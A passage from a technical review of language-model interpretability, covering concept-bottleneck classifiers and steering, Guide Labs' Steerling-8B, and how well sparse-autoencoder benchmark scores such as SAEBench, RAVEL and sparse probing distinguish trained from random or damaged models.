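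| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary model | Concept model, raw scores | Concept model, filtered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 248 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 216 | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 476 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With filtered scores, the model scored within about half a point of the ordinary one. But the filter uses the text's correct class. It sets a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a different class. If "overpriced" was on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. The labels for "overpriced" then partly mean "negative review", so the correct class leaks into the concept labels. The raw scores probably better show how much accuracy the model loses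 by using concepts.

People found the resulting units fairly easy to recognise. Crowdworkers rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5. A combination of two earlier methods scored 2.75, though it had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews said something was overpriced. The edit therefore mostly affected the intended reviews, but it also affected the remaining 564. Many unhappy customers complain about prices, so the 79% would be more informative if compared with the share among negative reviews in general.

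### Generating text

Text is harder to generate from named concepts alone, because no short list covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unlabelled coordinates beside the concept layer in the language model Llama 3 8B. The model can then bypass the concepts and rely on the unlabelled coordinates, which is the same problem that the second path creates in Khasia's layer.

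Koh and colleagues had suggested training such a side path not to contain the concepts, and Sun and colleagues did this. A linear classifier tries to recover the concept from the unlabelled coordinates, while those coordinates train to leave it guessing. To test steering, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class:

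| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Success without the adversarial training | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% |

Both versions detected the concepts in existing text almost equally well, with at least 94% accuracy. A coordinate can therefore match its named concept accurately but give weak control over it if the model has another route to the same information. Closing that route improved control substantially without any noise or KL penalty.

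Information may still leak through the unlabelled coordinates. If one of them were 0 for sports news and randomly +1 or −1 for business news, a linear classifier trained in the usual way would learn nothing from it, but a nonlinear one could tell the two apart perfectly.

Control also reduced fluency on most datasets. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama 3 to measure the perplexity of the generated text, which is lower when text is more predictable. On Yelp it rose from 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model to 13.0, a difference of 0.68 nats per token. It also rose on film reviews and news, and fell slightly on DBpedia. The paper describes the results as similar, even though perplexity on Yelp nearly doubled. The text models also had far fewer concepts than the classifiers, because their only concepts were the 2 to 14 classes of each dataset.

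### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has since trained a language model with concepts built in from the start. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company also says that users can trace each generated token to human-understandable concepts and strengthen or suppress those concepts without retraining.

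Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies this to harmful outputs. The company identifies the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, then suppresses them while the model runs. Examples like this show that the concepts can affect the output. Judging how specific the edits are would also require knowing how often they damage harmless answers on related subjects, such as a chemistry lesson.

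A pseudonymous commenter in a forum thread titled *Steerling-8B* raises a more basic objection. The commenter understands the design as a sparse autoencoder just before the output layer, with an extra loss that matches its features to labelled concepts. Such a loss rewards features for matching their labels, so they might do so without driving the model's decisions. The results of Sun and colleagues without adversarial training show that this worry is realistic. Successful edits to a concept are good evidence that its feature does affect decisions, but they don't rule out that the same information also reaches the output by other routes.

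Steerling-8B also learned concepts that nobody named in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including British spelling, typing errors and the word for "you" in six languages. Their names come from inspecting the trained model, so these names need the same checks as the labels people give to unsupervised variational latents.

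## What interpretability scores can show

Checking latents by hand is slow, so researchers mostly compare architectures with automatic scores. They developed the common scores for sparse autoencoders. A largely random network does nearly as well as a trained one on some of these scores, and a design can also score well just because few of its latents ever activate. The scores can reveal a bad design, but they are not yet reliable enough to rank two similar ones.

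### How the scores work

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight measures and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. Most of these measures treat each latent (each coordinate of the SAE's code) as a candidate feature.

In automatic labelling, a language model uses a latent's description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of them do and the other ten are random, so always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time. A score of 0.79 is only about 8 percentage points above that baseline.

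Sparse probing starts from a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language. It picks the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them and reports its accuracy. Accuracy was 0.65 with the residual stream coordinates of Gemma 2 2B in place of latents, and significantly higher with all the SAEs.

The absorption score uses the first letters of words. A classifier trained on the residual stream provides the direction for "begins with s". Suppose the main "s" latent only partly captures this direction on the word "snake", contributing 3 units along it, and a snake latent contributes 1 more. Absorption on that word is then 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4.

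Spurious-correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. For example, it learns to tell professors from nurses using data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it can rely on gender. Researchers then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much accuracy the classifier regains on balanced data. If the biased classifier is 70% accurate, an unbiased one 90% and the edited one 76%, the edit recovers 6 of the 20 percentage points between the first two, for a score of 0.3.

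Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several classes, then removes the latents that most affect one classifier. If that classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is the difference, 0.15.

Another measure, RAVEL, tests how editing latent values changes the language model's output. For example, it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

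Different designs do best on different measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. A judge used a latent's description to decide whether the right tokens were marked in each passage.

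The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's word embeddings with fresh random noise for every token, and the scores fell almost to chance. A good score therefore requires a consistent link between the text and the activations, but the network doesn't have to learn that link.

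A random network still produces a consistent signal for the word "snake", for example, and a sparse autoencoder can detect it. Latents from random networks were mostly active on one or a few different tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in deeper layers were active on more different tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues found activity concentrated on few tokens even in networks that had learned nothing. This complicates the evidence from TopK language models, where Takahashi and colleagues treated activity on fewer tokens as a sign of specialisation. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average labelling score doesn't show whether an SAE has found a trained model's learned features. They don't conclude that SAEs miss those features.

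### Partly random dictionaries

A related test keeps the language model intact and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. These results are for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
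| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper reports that its baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline achieved all three. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by a small margin.

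The version with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. Each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the starting point, and two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the vectors could still learn a good deal. The versions with a fixed random part are a stricter test, and they were clearly worse at editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for labelling.

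Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that features are meaningful either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. The same caution applies to VAEase, because Lu and colleagues judged it mainly by its reconstruction error and its number of active latents.

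### An audit with known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these scores. One test damaged a good SAE on purpose. Chanin shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but wrote a different latent's direction. Another version had random weights and about the same number of active latents:

| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
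|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Spurious-correlation removal, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder left the labelling and probing scores unchanged, because both depend only on when a latent is active. So neither score can show when a latent's effect on the model is unrelated to its label. With random weights, the labelling score was close to the 71% a judge would get by always answering "no".

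The two removal scores did detect the damage, but they failed other tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features and checked whether higher-scoring SAEs had recovered the true directions better. For sparse probing, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents removed, it was −0.03. For spurious-correlation removal, it was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so at that setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious-correlation removal.

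Both removal scores also sometimes fell as an SAE's training progressed. Chanin recommends against using either. The audit couldn't check labelling or RAVEL against known features, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

Even the better scores vary when researchers rerun them on the same SAE. Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs scored once each at 0.016 for labelling, 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.012 for probing with five. The ParityTransformer's lead of 0.016 over a TopK SAE in probing is small on this scale. Retraining adds more variation. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three random seeds each, every seed gave a different winner on one-latent probing and on several other scores.

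### Opposite results for one pair

A revised version of the paper by Baker and Li shows how much the choice of score can matter for a variational design. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with a variational one on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each had 8,192 latents, but only 1,474 were live in the variational SAE. Having fewer live latents makes both removal scores easier to raise, so Baker and Li cut the ordinary SAE down to its 1,474 most used latents:

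| Score | Variational | Ordinary, cut down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 |

The two scores disagreed at every number of latents Baker and Li removed (2, 5, 10 and 20). When they resampled the test examples, the 95% ranges for the average differences were +0.024 to +0.150 and −0.090 to −0.081, so noise in the test set doesn't explain the opposite signs. Baker and Li had predicted that one score would select rarely used latents and the other common ones, but both selected latents with similar usage. A study that used only one of these scores could have reported that the variational SAE was clearly better or clearly worse, depending on the score.

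Neither result is evidence about the effect of noise, because the variance was fixed and the model didn't sample. In other experiments, Baker and Li found that sampling severely damaged reconstruction. The variational SAE also trained without the extra loss that the ordinary SAE used to revive dead latents, which may be why so few of its latents stayed active.

### Editing against simple baselines

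RAVEL tests outputs directly, but its scores need a baseline. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, compared with roughly 0.7 for a good SAE on the same language model, so good edits don't require an unsupervised dictionary.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for steering. As Chanin notes, SAEs steered less well than prompting, which asks the model for the intended output. They also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts a model's average activation on text without a concept from its average on text with the concept, then uses the result as the steering direction.

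Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), cited in *CE-Bench* (2025), defend SAEs in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. The condition in their title is plausible, since steering with a latent that is active on text about football won't necessarily make a model write about football. But selecting features with labelled examples or trial edits gives the SAE extra help, so a fair baseline should have the same examples.

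The same standard applies to Khasia's suggestion that a variational latent offers a new way to control the model. Prompting and difference-in-means both work on an ordinary Transformer. To justify changing the architecture, edits to the latent should be more effective or more specific than these methods, or achieve the same result more efficiently.

### Why a small latent can look tidy

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 live latents. Two hundred have clear meanings and labelling scores of 0.95, while the other 800 score 0.75, so the average is 0.79. If a KL penalty then collapses every latent except 100 of the clear ones, the average rises to 0.95, although no latent has become clearer. SAEBench would report the higher average because it leaves dead latents out of its labelling sample. Someone inspecting the model by hand could also think the latents had become clearer, because they would find fewer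 confusing ones.

A penalty might favour clear latents. The latents that remain are probably the most useful for prediction, and these may represent common, simple distinctions such as punctuation. The penalty could then improve the average score by removing the model's harder concepts.

Having fewer latents also helps with the removal scores. Zeroing ten latents removes 0.7% of the latents in a dictionary of 1,474, but only 0.1% in a dictionary of 8,192. If gender information is spread over five latents in the small dictionary and 40 in the large one, zeroing ten can erase all of it from the small dictionary but perhaps only a quarter from the large one. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries usually did worse on spurious-correlation removal, even when they varied the number of latents removed. They suspect that concepts split into several narrower latents as a dictionary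 grows.

Sparse probing has the opposite bias, because it selects the best latents from the whole dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. If the strength of each match were an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best of 128 latents would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 73,728 about 4.3. A narrow variational bottleneck could therefore do better than a wide SAE on labelling and worse on probing just because it has fewer latents.

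### A fair comparison

Comparisons should begin with models that predict equally well, like the loss-matched pairs that Mack and colleagues trained. The models in their larger pair were also similarly accurate at choosing how a passage continues (37.0% for the dense model and 38.5% for the ParityTransformer).

The numbers of live latents should match too. Deleting latents from a finished SAE is a quick way to do this, but the remaining latents were not trained to work without the deleted ones. Training a smaller SAE from scratch avoids this problem. Baker and Li trained an ordinary SAE with 1,474 latents, and it scored 0.203 on targeted probe perturbation, slightly above the cut-down version's 0.191.

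Each design also needs several training runs. Baker and Li's main experiments use a permutation test, which pools the results for two designs and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large as the real one. With three runs of each design, there are only 20 possible splits, so even if every run of one design scores higher than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four runs of each, it can be as low as 0.03. Khasia's comparison had one run of each design.

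A random control shows how much of a score comes from the test itself. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training partly random versions alongside any new SAE design, on the same data and with the same settings. For a narrow latent, researchers could run a control that takes even less compute. They could record the latent vectors, rotate them all by the same random rotation and label the new coordinates. The rotated vectors contain the same information, so a consistent drop in the labelling score would show that the original axes are easier to label than random ones. Repeating this on a model trained without noise would show whether the noise caused the difference.

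Researchers should test edits on the model's output, measuring both the intended change and any side effects. Labelling and probing can't replace this test, as Chanin's shuffled decoder shows. For a variational latent, researchers should also run every test with the noise setting the model will have when deployed, because a latent can carry much more information when the noise is off.
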